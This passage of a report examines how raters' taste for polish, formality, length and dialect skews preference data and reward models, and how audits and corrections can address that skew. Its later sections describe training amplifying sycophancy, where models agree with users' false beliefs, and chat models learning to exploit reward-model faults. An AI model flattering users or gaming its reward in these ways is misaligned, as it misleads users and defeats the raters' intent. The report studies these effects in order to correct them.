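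Kabir and colleagues showed both answers in the same typeface and text format, though five participants still said they preferred an answer partly for its look, such as its highlighting. The answers also had different authors and often proposed different solutions. Over the full set of questions, ChatGPT's answers were about a quarter longer on average. An analysis of 2,000 further questions found that its answers were also more formal and expressed less negative emotion than the human ones. Any of these differences could have swayed participants, and the study's design cannot separate their effects.

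In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said they had accepted wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical, thorough and easy to read, while six blamed their own lack of expertise. Six said language style affected which answers they preferred; four of them liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured prose and two liked the casual tone of the human answers. However, people aren't always right about their own reasons. Participants could also tell which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so some may have been choosing a source they trusted.

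The study is good evidence that programmers miss errors even when they can search the web and run code, as these participants could. To show that formal prose caused the misses, a study would have to compare the same wrong solution written in casual and formal English.

### Scientific prose before and after polishing

Two studies from 2026 come closer to isolating polish, because readers compared an original text with a model's revision of it. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked colleagues and students which prompts they used to improve their own writing, then had GPT-3.5 apply prompts such as "Please polish the following text" to paragraphs from papers on language technology. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 pairs, two readers per pair, and said which version better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently".

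| Quality | Average preference for the polished version (−2 to +2) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The effect size is the average preference divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The result for trustworthiness fell just short of statistical significance.

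Readers found the polished version clearer but hardly more trustworthy, whereas a strong halo effect would have raised ratings of all four qualities together. This suggests that experts asked about each quality separately can credit good prose without believing the content more. A weak halo effect remains possible because all four averages shifted in the same direction. Some readers clearly trusted the human originals more, while others clearly trusted the revisions more.

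In a larger set of 3,000 paragraphs, GPT-3.5's revisions used longer and more complex words than the originals. This may still be consistent with Oppenheimer's finding that long words put readers off, because these readers were specialists who knew the vocabulary, and the revisions also changed sentence structure and content, often by removing references. Miletić and Falk also chose their pairs from among the revisions that differed most from the originals, so lighter editing would probably have had less effect.

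The second study, *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), suggests that labels matter as much as prose. It showed 69 people with training in machine learning or related fields three abstracts of the same paper: the human-written original, a version of the original edited by Llama 3.1, and one that Llama wrote from the full text. Overall, participants chose the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others 27% or 28% of the time. Participants who knew which abstract was which chose the edited one 55% of the time. Among those who didn't know, no version had a significant lead.

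Much of the apparent preference for polished abstracts may therefore have been approval of collaboration between a person and a model. The group without labels made only 98 choices, too few to rule out a modest preference for the edited text. Its members also disagreed about technical language, which some saw as a sign of expertise and others as an obstacle. Neither condition quite matches an ordinary rating task, in which the rater knows that a model wrote both answers.

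### Polite replies from people and models

In one experiment, readers preferred models' writing to people's without knowing the source, though the reason is unclear. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used short scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, their presentation. Each scenario stated what the person replying thought, and most also stated whether that person wanted to be informative, kind or both. People recruited online wrote replies, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Then 156 evaluators chose between a human reply and a model's, and picked the model's 66% of the time.

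The models used more formal vocabulary than people did, tending to write "excellent" or "fabulous" where people wrote "great" or "awesome". They also used more hedging and indirect phrasing, even in praise. But Zhao and Hawkins found that word choice differed only slightly between preferred and rejected replies, and that politeness strategies did not differ significantly. A classifier could tell human replies from the models' with 83% accuracy, but preferred replies from rejected ones with only 54%.

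This is weaker evidence against an effect of wording than it may seem. Evaluators rejected the model's reply in a third of the trials, so even a classifier that recognised every model reply would have picked the preferred one only 66% of the time. Wording could have influenced many choices even if the two groups of replies looked much alike. Zhao and Hawkins say they can't explain the preference, but guess that evaluators ignored the speaker's true opinion and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. If they are right, the evaluators judged tone even though the scenario gave them the facts, as a rater might when content is harder to judge than tone.

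### Dialect and non-native English

The closest experiment on dialect, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), tested users of an AI system, not raters. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of someone's watch. They could accept a suggestion from an AI agent or rely on their own memory. One agent wrote in standard American English. The other wrote in African American English for 498 Black participants who used that dialect, and in Queer slang for 487 LGBTQ+ participants who used that slang.

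The speakers of African American English preferred the agent that used standard English (effect size 0.44). They also trusted it somewhat more (0.19) and accepted its suggestions slightly more often (0.12). The speakers of Queer slang had no overall preference. The first group's results are useful to a rating programme because they show that people can clearly prefer how an agent speaks while following its advice only a little more often.

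Lambert's French-speaking students had also favoured the language of the majority, but factors other than prestige could also explain the preference here. Participants often described the standard agent as easier to understand and more formal. Some found the other agent's African American English fake or mocking, and one objected to an AI using it at all, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. GPT-4 wrote the dialect versions, which may have been poor imitations even though other participants had checked that they were recognisable.

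Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans, who tended to want mainstream English from a model in formal settings and were more interested in African American English in informal ones. When a model was given suitable instructions and examples, other Black Americans judged its African American English to be about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, so poor imitation is avoidable, at least in an experiment.

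No published experiment appears to have tested whether raters judge a correct model answer less accurate because it is in non-native English. The closest evidence is the study of academic reviewers described earlier, which used scientific abstracts. No experiment appears to have asked people to rate right and wrong versions of the same model answer in both casual and formal English, as the four-version test would. For jargon, there are some human votes on rewritten answers, which a later section compares with reward models' scores.

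### Prestige, ease of reading or a better explanation

A reader may prefer polished prose because it sounds educated, is pleasant to read, or explains the subject better. Asking people which version they like can't separate these reasons, so the most useful studies also measured what readers thought of the author or what they understood.

*From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared scientists' own summaries of their papers in the journal *PNAS* with short GPT-4 summaries that used more common words. People who read the simpler summaries thought the scientists more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. In a further experiment, readers of the simpler summaries also understood the research better. Since GPT-4 wrote all the simpler summaries and scientists wrote all the complex ones, differences in content may have contributed to these results.

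A text can also become easier to read without readers understanding it much better. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) gave 4,563 people difficult passages from fields they had not studied, such as medicine, law and finance. Some read the originals and others read versions simplified by Google's Gemini. Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals, and the gain was largest for biomedical papers, at 14.6 percentage points. They also found the task easier and felt more confident in their answers. Confidence rose significantly in more subjects than accuracy did, so in some fields simplification may have made people feel they understood more without much improving their understanding.

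In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 people preferred model-written explanations to human ones overall, and rated the easier-to-read ones as clearer. The ratings don't show whether people learned more from the explanations they rated higher. Simplifying can also remove content. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific training leaned towards simplified summaries, but replacing terms such as "latent variables" with everyday paraphrases made some of the summaries less precise.

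A rating programme can tell the three explanations apart by adding two questions to the matched test. After reading one version of an answer, each rater answers a comprehension question about it and says how sure they are. If the formal version is harder to understand but raters still judge it more accurate, prestige is the likely reason. If a polished version makes raters surer but no more likely to answer correctly, they are responding to how easily it reads, and their preference is not evidence that the explanation is clearer.

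## How to look for the bias in preference data already collected

Many rating programmes already hold thousands of votes, and analysing them costs far less than running a matched test. The analysis can show which styles win, but it is harder to tell why they win, because nobody arranged for the answers to differ only in style.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

The best-known method comes from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. It ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model that gives each model a single score, instead of scoring each answer. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site added terms for the length and layout of the answers, a method it called style control:

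log-odds(left answer wins) = (score of left model − score of right model) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × lists + γ₄ × bold

Each of the last four terms is a difference between the two answers, weighted by a coefficient γ. The regression estimates the models' scores and the coefficients together by finding the values that make the actual votes most probable. The scores then rank the models as if all their answers had the same length and layout.

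LMSYS measures each difference in proportion to the total:

relative difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) hardly matter in an answer of 500 tokens but double an answer of 20. The formula gives 0.02 for 520 tokens against 500, and 0.33 for 40 against 20. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes, which makes the coefficients comparable.

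*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reports the following coefficients. The last column converts each one into the chance that an answer wins if it leads by one standard deviation on that feature and the two models are otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.020 | 50.5% |
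| Bold text | 0.014 | 50.3% |

For length, the longer answer's chance of winning against an equally strong model is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.238)) = 55.9%. How much longer it has to be depends on the dataset. If the standard deviation of the relative difference in length were one third, it would have to be twice as long as its rival. The same advantage would raise a stronger model's chance of winning from 73% to about 78%.

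Small advantages can still change a ranking when many models have similar scores. In August 2024, style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The 2025 analysis also used a language model to sort answers into five tones. The coefficients were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. The very negative coefficient may be close to zero because some users ask a model to insult them and reward it for doing so. Emoji made almost no difference (−0.004). In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects the length of the very positive answers and the ability of the models that wrote them.

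Arena has since adapted the method to different kinds of votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

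Auditors can practise on Arena's data. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published with 140,000 conversations from 2025, reported that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. The released data include the length and formatting counts needed for style control. LMArena also publishes its ranking code, described in *Arena-Rank*. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also ranked models since July 2026 using reward models built on its users' votes, so those users' tastes may now affect rankings of answers they never saw.

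None of the terms in Arena's regression measures register or expressed confidence, but a programme can add any feature that an auditor can count or label. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed Arena votes with measures of readability and tone, and let users' tastes vary with the prompt. Users strongly disliked tentative answers. They valued complex language in mathematics and coding but disliked it in most requests for practical guidance. A single coefficient for formal language would average these opposite tastes and might be near zero.

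Caoui accounted for each model's general ability by using its benchmark scores. Those scores don't show whether a particular tentative answer was wrong, so some of the dislike of tentative answers may have been deserved.

### Using a model to label confidence and correctness

Formality and confidence are harder for a program to measure than the number of headers in an answer. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge such traits. For each of 40 traits, Gemini read a pair of answers and picked the one that showed more of the trait, or declined to pick either. The paper applied this method to 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, about 8,000 from PRISM, and 10,000 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset with votes from experts, non-experts and an AI judge.

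They then calculated two quantities for each trait. Relevance is how often the trait differs, meaning the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one answer. Kappa is how strongly the trait predicts the vote in those pairs:

kappa = 2 × (share of votes for the answer with more of the trait) − 1

A kappa of 0 means voters chose that answer half the time, and a kappa of 1 means they always chose it. A negative kappa means they tended to choose the other answer.

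| Trait | Arena: pairs that differ | Arena: kappa | PRISM: pairs that differ | PRISM: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 96% | 0.16 | 94% | 0.27 |
| More structured formatting | 71% | 0.24 | 20% | 0.46 |
| More factually correct | 30% | 0.35 | 26% | 0.51 |
| More confident | 43% | 0.23 | 44% | 0.22 |
| More formal | 46% | 0.06 | 59% | 0.29 |
| Admits more limits or uncertainty | 27% | −0.18 | 36% | −0.04 |

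Findeis and colleagues multiply the two quantities to get a trait's strength, which is their main measure. On Arena, strength is 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for correctness. Verbosity has the greater strength only because almost every pair differs in length, not because users cared more about length than correctness. Correctness has the higher kappa. When Gemini judged one answer more correct, users chose it about 67% of the time, while they chose the more verbose answer about 58% of the time.

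Strength still helps predict what a reward model might learn, since a feature that varies in nearly every pair has more chances to influence training. An auditor needs the kappas to find out what raters do when they must choose between style and correctness.

Voters chose the more formal answer about 53% of the time on Arena and 64% in PRISM, which has more contentious topics. In MultiPref, the AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred formal language more strongly (a strength of 0.17) than non-experts (0.12 or 0.13) or experts (0.10 or 0.11) did. These figures do not control for other traits, and formal answers may also have been longer or better.

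The correctness labels are the weakest part of the method. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs. Where both they and Gemini saw a difference, Gemini agreed with them 95% of the time on verbosity and 84% on confidence, but only 64% on correctness. The two researchers agreed with each other on 90% of such choices about correctness, so the task was not too vague to label consistently.

Gemini also tended to label the same answers as more correct, more verbose, more confident and better formatted. Those qualities may in fact occur together, or Gemini's labels may have been subject to the same halo effect as human ratings. If a labeller marks answers as more accurate because they sound confident, an audit based on its labels will seem to show that raters reward accuracy when they are rewarding tone.

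A second labeller can expose some of these problems. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated part of the labelling, it rated GPT-5.1-Chat as more confident than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.44), while Gemini had rated it as slightly less confident (−0.12). Both rated it as less formal. A labeller that works well for one trait can therefore fail on another, and a programme should check each trait it relies on against human judgments.

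### What people say they value and what they reward

It would be simpler to ask raters what they care about. The 2026 re-analysis of PRISM by Chen and colleagues, mentioned in the section on confidence, tested how far such statements can be trusted. PRISM's 1,396 participants rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and helpfulness, and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models.

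The researchers chose a text measure for each of seven attributes. For helpfulness, for example, they used the similarity between prompt and answer. They also added five features that were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI.

Among answers to the same prompt, ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. The same increase was associated with 3.69 more points for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 1.58 for coherence. Together, the five features nobody had asked about explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven measures based on the survey.

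People's stated priorities were of little use in predicting these weights. Participants who considered an attribute more important did not reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored well on its text measure. The average difference was 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

The text measures were probably too crude to detect the link, since participants did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on the attributes they valued. For "factual and informative", the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, which a false answer can contain as easily as a true one. An auditor who finds no link between raters' instructions and their votes should therefore suspect the measure before concluding that raters misunderstood their own preferences.

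Concrete statements were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. To learn about raters' taste for length or formal wording, people running a feedback programme should ask about those features by name, then compare the replies with the votes.

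In later turns of PRISM conversations, participants also rated two answers from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the comparison. Longer answers still received higher ratings, but by only 1.84 points per standard deviation of length. Even this difference may reflect quality, because one model can write a good answer and a poor one to the same prompt, and the good one may be longer.

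### Why a style coefficient is not a causal effect

Length and polish often accompany real quality. The longer answer was more useful to the cook in La Paz, for instance. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If a regression includes length but not quality, the estimated effect of length will be confounded, because it will include some of the effect of quality on votes.

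A feature's coefficient can depend heavily on what else is in the regression. In LMSYS's 2024 figures, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression included only formatting, and 0.031 once it also included length. Most of the apparent preference for lists was due to length, and some of the apparent preference for length may be due to unmeasured features.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyzes votes from a rival leaderboard. Answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer. The regression also linked slower loading to more votes. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. The result therefore doesn't show that slowing a chatbot down would improve it.

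A hypothetical set of votes shows how serious the error can be. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one polished and one rough answer, and ignore polish. They choose the correct answer 80% of the time when only one is correct, and split evenly when both are.

| Which answer is correct | Pairs | Votes for the polished answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 300 | 50% |
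| Only the polished one | 350 | 280 | 80% |
| Only the rough one | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |

The polished answer wins 59% of the votes because it is more often correct. An auditor without the first column would estimate a polish coefficient of ln(590/410), or 0.36, even though the voters have no bias toward polish.

Style control can also take away a lead that a model has earned. Suppose that models A and B wrote these answers, that A wrote the polished one in 70% of the pairs, and that the table's percentages hold whichever model wrote the polished one. Then A is right and B wrong in 26% of pairs, and the reverse is true in only 14%, so A deserves to win the vote, which it does with about 54%. But a style-controlled regression, with terms for the models and for polish, fits these votes exactly by giving A and B equal scores and attributing the whole difference to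 polish.

Confounding can also hide a bias. If the polished answers in a dataset were more often wrong, raters' preference for polish and their dislike of errors could largely cancel out, leaving the coefficient for polish close to zero.

In the invented case, adding gold labels for correctness to the regression reduces the coefficient for polish to zero. Gold labels remove only part of the confounding in real data, because answers also differ in relevance and completeness, and some labels are wrong.

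### Carrying out an audit

The following steps use the votes a programme already has, plus a modest number of new labels.

1. Find the exact question raters answered, since it determines whether a preference for polish counts as a bias.
2. Choose the style features before looking at the results. Count length, formatting, weakeners and strengtheners with a program. Have a language model label formality and overall confidence, and check each trait against people's judgments on at least a hundred pairs.
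3. For every feature, report separately how often pairs differ and how often raters chose the answer with more of it. If only 3% of pairs differ in register, the votes say little about register.
4. Fit the Bradley-Terry regression with terms for the models and for position, then add length, formatting and the remaining features in turn. A coefficient that shrinks sharply when another feature enters was partly measuring that feature.
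5. Ask experts to check the correctness of answers in a random sample of pairs, without seeing the votes. If correctness differs in 30% of pairs, as Gemini's labels suggest for Arena, 1,000 checked pairs will yield about 300 in which the answers differ in correctness. Refit the regression on the sample with correctness included, and compare how often polished and rough errors beat a correct answer.
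6. Repeat the analysis for each kind of task and, where numbers allow, each group of raters. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole raters or sessions, not single votes. One session in LMArena's data contained 118 votes.

An experiment is justified if style still predicts votes among equally correct answers and the effect exceeds a limit the programme set in advance. An experiment is also necessary if two features nearly always occur together, for instance if every formal answer is also long, because regression can't then separate their effects reliably. The experiment separates them by rewriting the same answers in two styles.

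The coefficient also gives a rough idea of how many ratings the experiment would need. A coefficient of 0.2 for a one-unit difference in style means that raters choose the favoured style about 55% of the time when both answers are equally correct. A matched test needs about 785 independent ratings to detect that preference. For a coefficient of 0.03, close to Arena's for headers, it would need about 35,000, and few programmes would learn enough from the result to justify collecting that many.

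## How a small rater preference grows in training, and how to correct it there

An audit may show that raters favour a style by only two or three votes in every hundred. After training, that style can appear in a far larger share of answers than those votes would suggest, because the model is trained to score highly rather than to match the raters' proportions. The size of the shift depends on how hard the developer trains and on whether the reward model learned the raters' preference accurately.

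### From 52.4% to 72%

To keep the chat model from drifting into strange but high-scoring answers, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average score − β × divergence from the starting model

where β is the strength of the penalty. The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) is zero when the model gives every answer the same probability as before, and it grows as the probabilities move apart.

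Suppose the model can write an answer in formal or plain English, and the formal version scores d points more. Let q be the probability that the starting model writes the formal version, and p the probability after training. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

p × d − β × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + d/β

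so training multiplies the odds of the formal version by exp(d/β). Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, aims at the same optimum.

Juzek and Ward found a 52.4% preference for overused words, which is a lead of about 0.096 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The table shows the formula's results for a lead of that size.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of the favoured style, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
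|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 52.4% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.61 | 72% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 6.83 | 87% | 43% |

With a penalty of β = 1, a model that starts from an even split ends up using the style exactly as often as raters chose it. Any weaker penalty exaggerates both the preference and any error in estimating it. The 95% interval around Juzek and Ward's figure runs from roughly 49% to 55%, which widens to 40% to 88% at β = 0.1.

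The calculation assumes that the reward model scores every answer in the favoured style higher by exactly the amount that fits the raters' choices, that this amount is unrelated to the rest of the score, and that no other reward signal affects style. It also assumes that β applies to scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a developer doubles all the scores before training, the shift in log-odds also doubles for the same β.

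The least realistic assumption is that training reaches the optimum. Answers differ in much more than style. If those other differences give the scores a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of one point, the average score at the optimum for β = 0.1 would be ten standard deviations above the starting model's, and training could hardly raise it that far. A gentler method is to sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With 16 samples and the same spread of scores, this would increase the favoured style's share of answers from 50% to only about 54%. The 72% figure therefore shows the direction of the drift and how far it could go, but it is not a forecast.

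Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a more general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(score/β). (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value means harder training.) The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers in a style can make that style more common even if its average score is lower. They also show that counting wins can mislead, because a style can win most comparisons narrowly but lose a few so heavily that its average score is lower.

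Researchers tested the direction of the effect on flattery. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring of several samples made agreement more common as the number of samples rose, while on the remaining prompts it made agreement rarer. This supports the prediction about direction, but it is weak evidence of how large the drift would be for register or polish.

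### When a change of style costs accuracy

The same formula amplifies a preference for correct answers. In the worked example for the matched test, correctness added 1.0 to the log-odds. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, and a style advantage of 0.096 is too small to offset it. Hard training therefore nearly eliminates the errors that a reward model can reliably detect.

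Errors that the reward model can't detect don't lower an answer's score, so style determines which answer scores higher. Training toward formal answers then raises the error rate only if formal answers are less accurate than plain ones. Suppose the starting model writes half its answers formally, and 30% of the formal answers contain an undetected error, compared with 20% of the plain ones. Its overall error rate is 25%. If training raises the formal share to 72%, the error rate rises to about 27%.

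The risk to accuracy is greatest when raters prefer a style that tends to accompany mistakes, and unwarranted confidence is the most likely example. Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers may also notice fewer errors in more confident answers.

### What reward models learn from the votes

Shapira and colleagues treat the reward model as accurately reflecting what raters prefer, in which case the remedy lies with the raters. But a reward model learns from a limited number of votes and may pick up a preference that the raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this by comparing the reward model's preferences with the raters' on the same pairs of answers.

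The researchers took 100 questions for each of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each question they rewrote an answer twice, as in the RATE method described earlier, to make a counterfactual pair in which one version had more of the feature. Three people judged each pair. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed expertise. Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, then scored the same pairs.

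Among pairs with a clear majority, people chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The reward models were close to indifferent to jargon where people clearly disliked it. For length, the reward models reversed the human preference: they chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time.

The other features show that the gap isn't universal. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models chose it somewhat less often.

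The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. Their agreement with humans on jargon was no better than chance, since two judges choosing independently would disagree on about 49% of pairs if one picked the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%.

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Features that people slightly disliked therefore tended to raise the reward models' scores. This average is only a rough summary, because people and reward models agreed on structure but disagreed sharply on jargon.

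The training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The paper treats these labels as human choices, although some datasets in the collection, such as OffsetBias, relied heavily on language models. A reward model that reproduced the 54.4% preference exactly would score the answer with jargon 0.18 higher, enough to turn an even split into about 85:15 at β = 0.1.

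Jargon won more often than not in the training data but lost four times out of five in the test. In ordinary data, a rater who picks an expert answer over a vague one also picks its vocabulary. The test compared answers that differed in vocabulary but not in expertise. It also used heavy jargon, such as the paper's example of "hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure. The reward models seem to have learned jargon as a sign of a good answer and kept rewarding it when the answer was no better. The same confounding affects audits of votes, but here it affects the scores that train the chat model.

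Zhou and colleagues' figures on hedging suggest a similar gap, since a reward model penalised doubtful wording far more heavily than raters had.

### Adding examples in which the style loses

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tried to correct the reward models with a method called counterfactual data augmentation. For jargon, it works as follows:

1. Find training pairs in which neither answer contains jargon.
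2. Have a language model, in this case GPT-4o, add jargon to the rejected answer and change nothing else.
3. Label the original chosen answer as better than the new version.
4. Train the reward model further on these pairs.

Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature were enough to change the scores. For jargon and structure, the researchers also mixed in 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the reward model would not train only on artificial examples. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though results varied widely between features. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

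| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For the other three features the intervals include zero, and the estimates for flattery and structure show a change for the worse. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. A developer should therefore collect human votes on counterfactual pairs first, and correct a feature only if the reward model favours it more than people do.

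After the correction, the reward models chose jargon-heavy answers about as often as people did, but they still disagreed with people on at least a third of the pairs. Two judges who each choose jargon a fifth of the time, for unrelated reasons, would disagree about that often. The correction seems to have taught the reward models to reject jargon in general, but not to recognize when people find it useful. The pairs added for the correction could hardly teach that, because the jargon is always in the losing answer. To keep precise terms such as "vapour pressure", a developer would need to add pairs in which the technical answer is rightly preferred.

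The researchers tested single questions in English and did not train a chat model with the corrected scores. Their results show that added examples can change a reward model, but not how much the finished model's writing would change.

### Subtracting a penalty or training less hard

A developer can also correct the reward model's scores during training without changing the reward model. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for flattery, which subtracts a fixed amount from an answer's score whenever the answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, among all models that flatter no more than the starting model, this method yields the one closest to the model that uncorrected training would produce. In the example of formal and plain English, subtracting the formal answers' lead of 0.096 from each of their scores would keep the split at 50:50.

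They did not try the correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery. The correction's weak point is the detector used to select which answers to penalise. A chat model in training may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses, much as it learns to exploit other faults in a reward model.

For style, the developer must also decide where the penalty applies. Shapira and colleagues apply theirs only to prompts that contain a false belief, where agreement is always a fault. Formal language is a fault in some answers, but a letter to a court requires it. The penalty should also remove only the part of the lead that clearer writing doesn't explain, and setting that amount takes a matched test.

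Increasing β is simpler, since it limits every kind of drift at once. But it also limits what the model learns about correctness, because it shrinks the effects of style and accuracy on the log-odds in the same proportion, leaving their relative weight unchanged.

### Reward models and African American Language

Dialect is a harder test of reward models because the training data contain so little of it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (also called African American English). They used a program to translate 1,843 RewardBench prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into the dialect, along with the answers. The program applies grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

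All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after translation into dialect. The fall averaged about 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored the refusal above an answer that gave a PIN in mainstream English, but below it in the dialect version. If the better answer stays better in translation, as the researchers assume, this is a fault regardless of how one thinks a chatbot should sound.

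They then tested whether reward models score the dialect itself lower. On the machine-translated answers, all 17 models gave mainstream English higher scores, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in the dialect paired with mainstream versions, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine the dialect, and two showed no clear preference.

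Mire and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the material. Tweets are unlike a chatbot's answers, and because the tweets had no prompts, the reward models had to score them as replies to an empty message. The translations may also have contributed, since a reward model may have penalized awkward English rather than the dialect itself. In an earlier check, speakers of the dialect thought text produced by the spelling rules kept the meaning well but rated its naturalness at only 3 out of 5.

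The two sets of pairs also differ in which version was the rewrite. In the machine-translated pairs it was the dialect version, while in most of the human-written pairs it was the mainstream one. If rewriting tends to make a text worse, this would count against the dialect in the first set and in its favour in the second. Translating the mainstream versions back into the dialect and comparing the two rewrites would help to test this.

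The direction may also depend on the subject. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both dialects, each followed by the same correct answer. Averaged over the models, scores were higher after the standard version for algorithm problems and higher after the dialect version for logic and planning, with no clear difference for mathematics. All the effects were 0.25 or smaller. Single words found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words found only in standard ones. Because Yang varied the question and not the answer, these results don't contradict the machine-translated ones, but they make it hard to argue that reward models apply one general penalty to the dialect.

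Mire and colleagues' last experiment kept the prompt in the dialect and varied the language of the reply. All 17 reward models scored the reply in mainstream English higher, so training on their scores would steer the chat model away from the user's dialect. Whether that is wrong depends on the user. In Basoah and colleagues' experiment, speakers of African American English preferred an agent that used standard English. Developers should let such users choose the language of the reply, rather than have it set by a reward model trained on few of their texts.

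### Does preference training remove prejudice against speakers?

A model can score a text fairly and still associate its dialect with stupidity or crime. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* adapted the matched-guise test to detect this. Without mentioning race, the researchers put tweets written in African American English or standard English into sentences such as "A person who says '...' tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a language model gave to adjectives for the two dialects.

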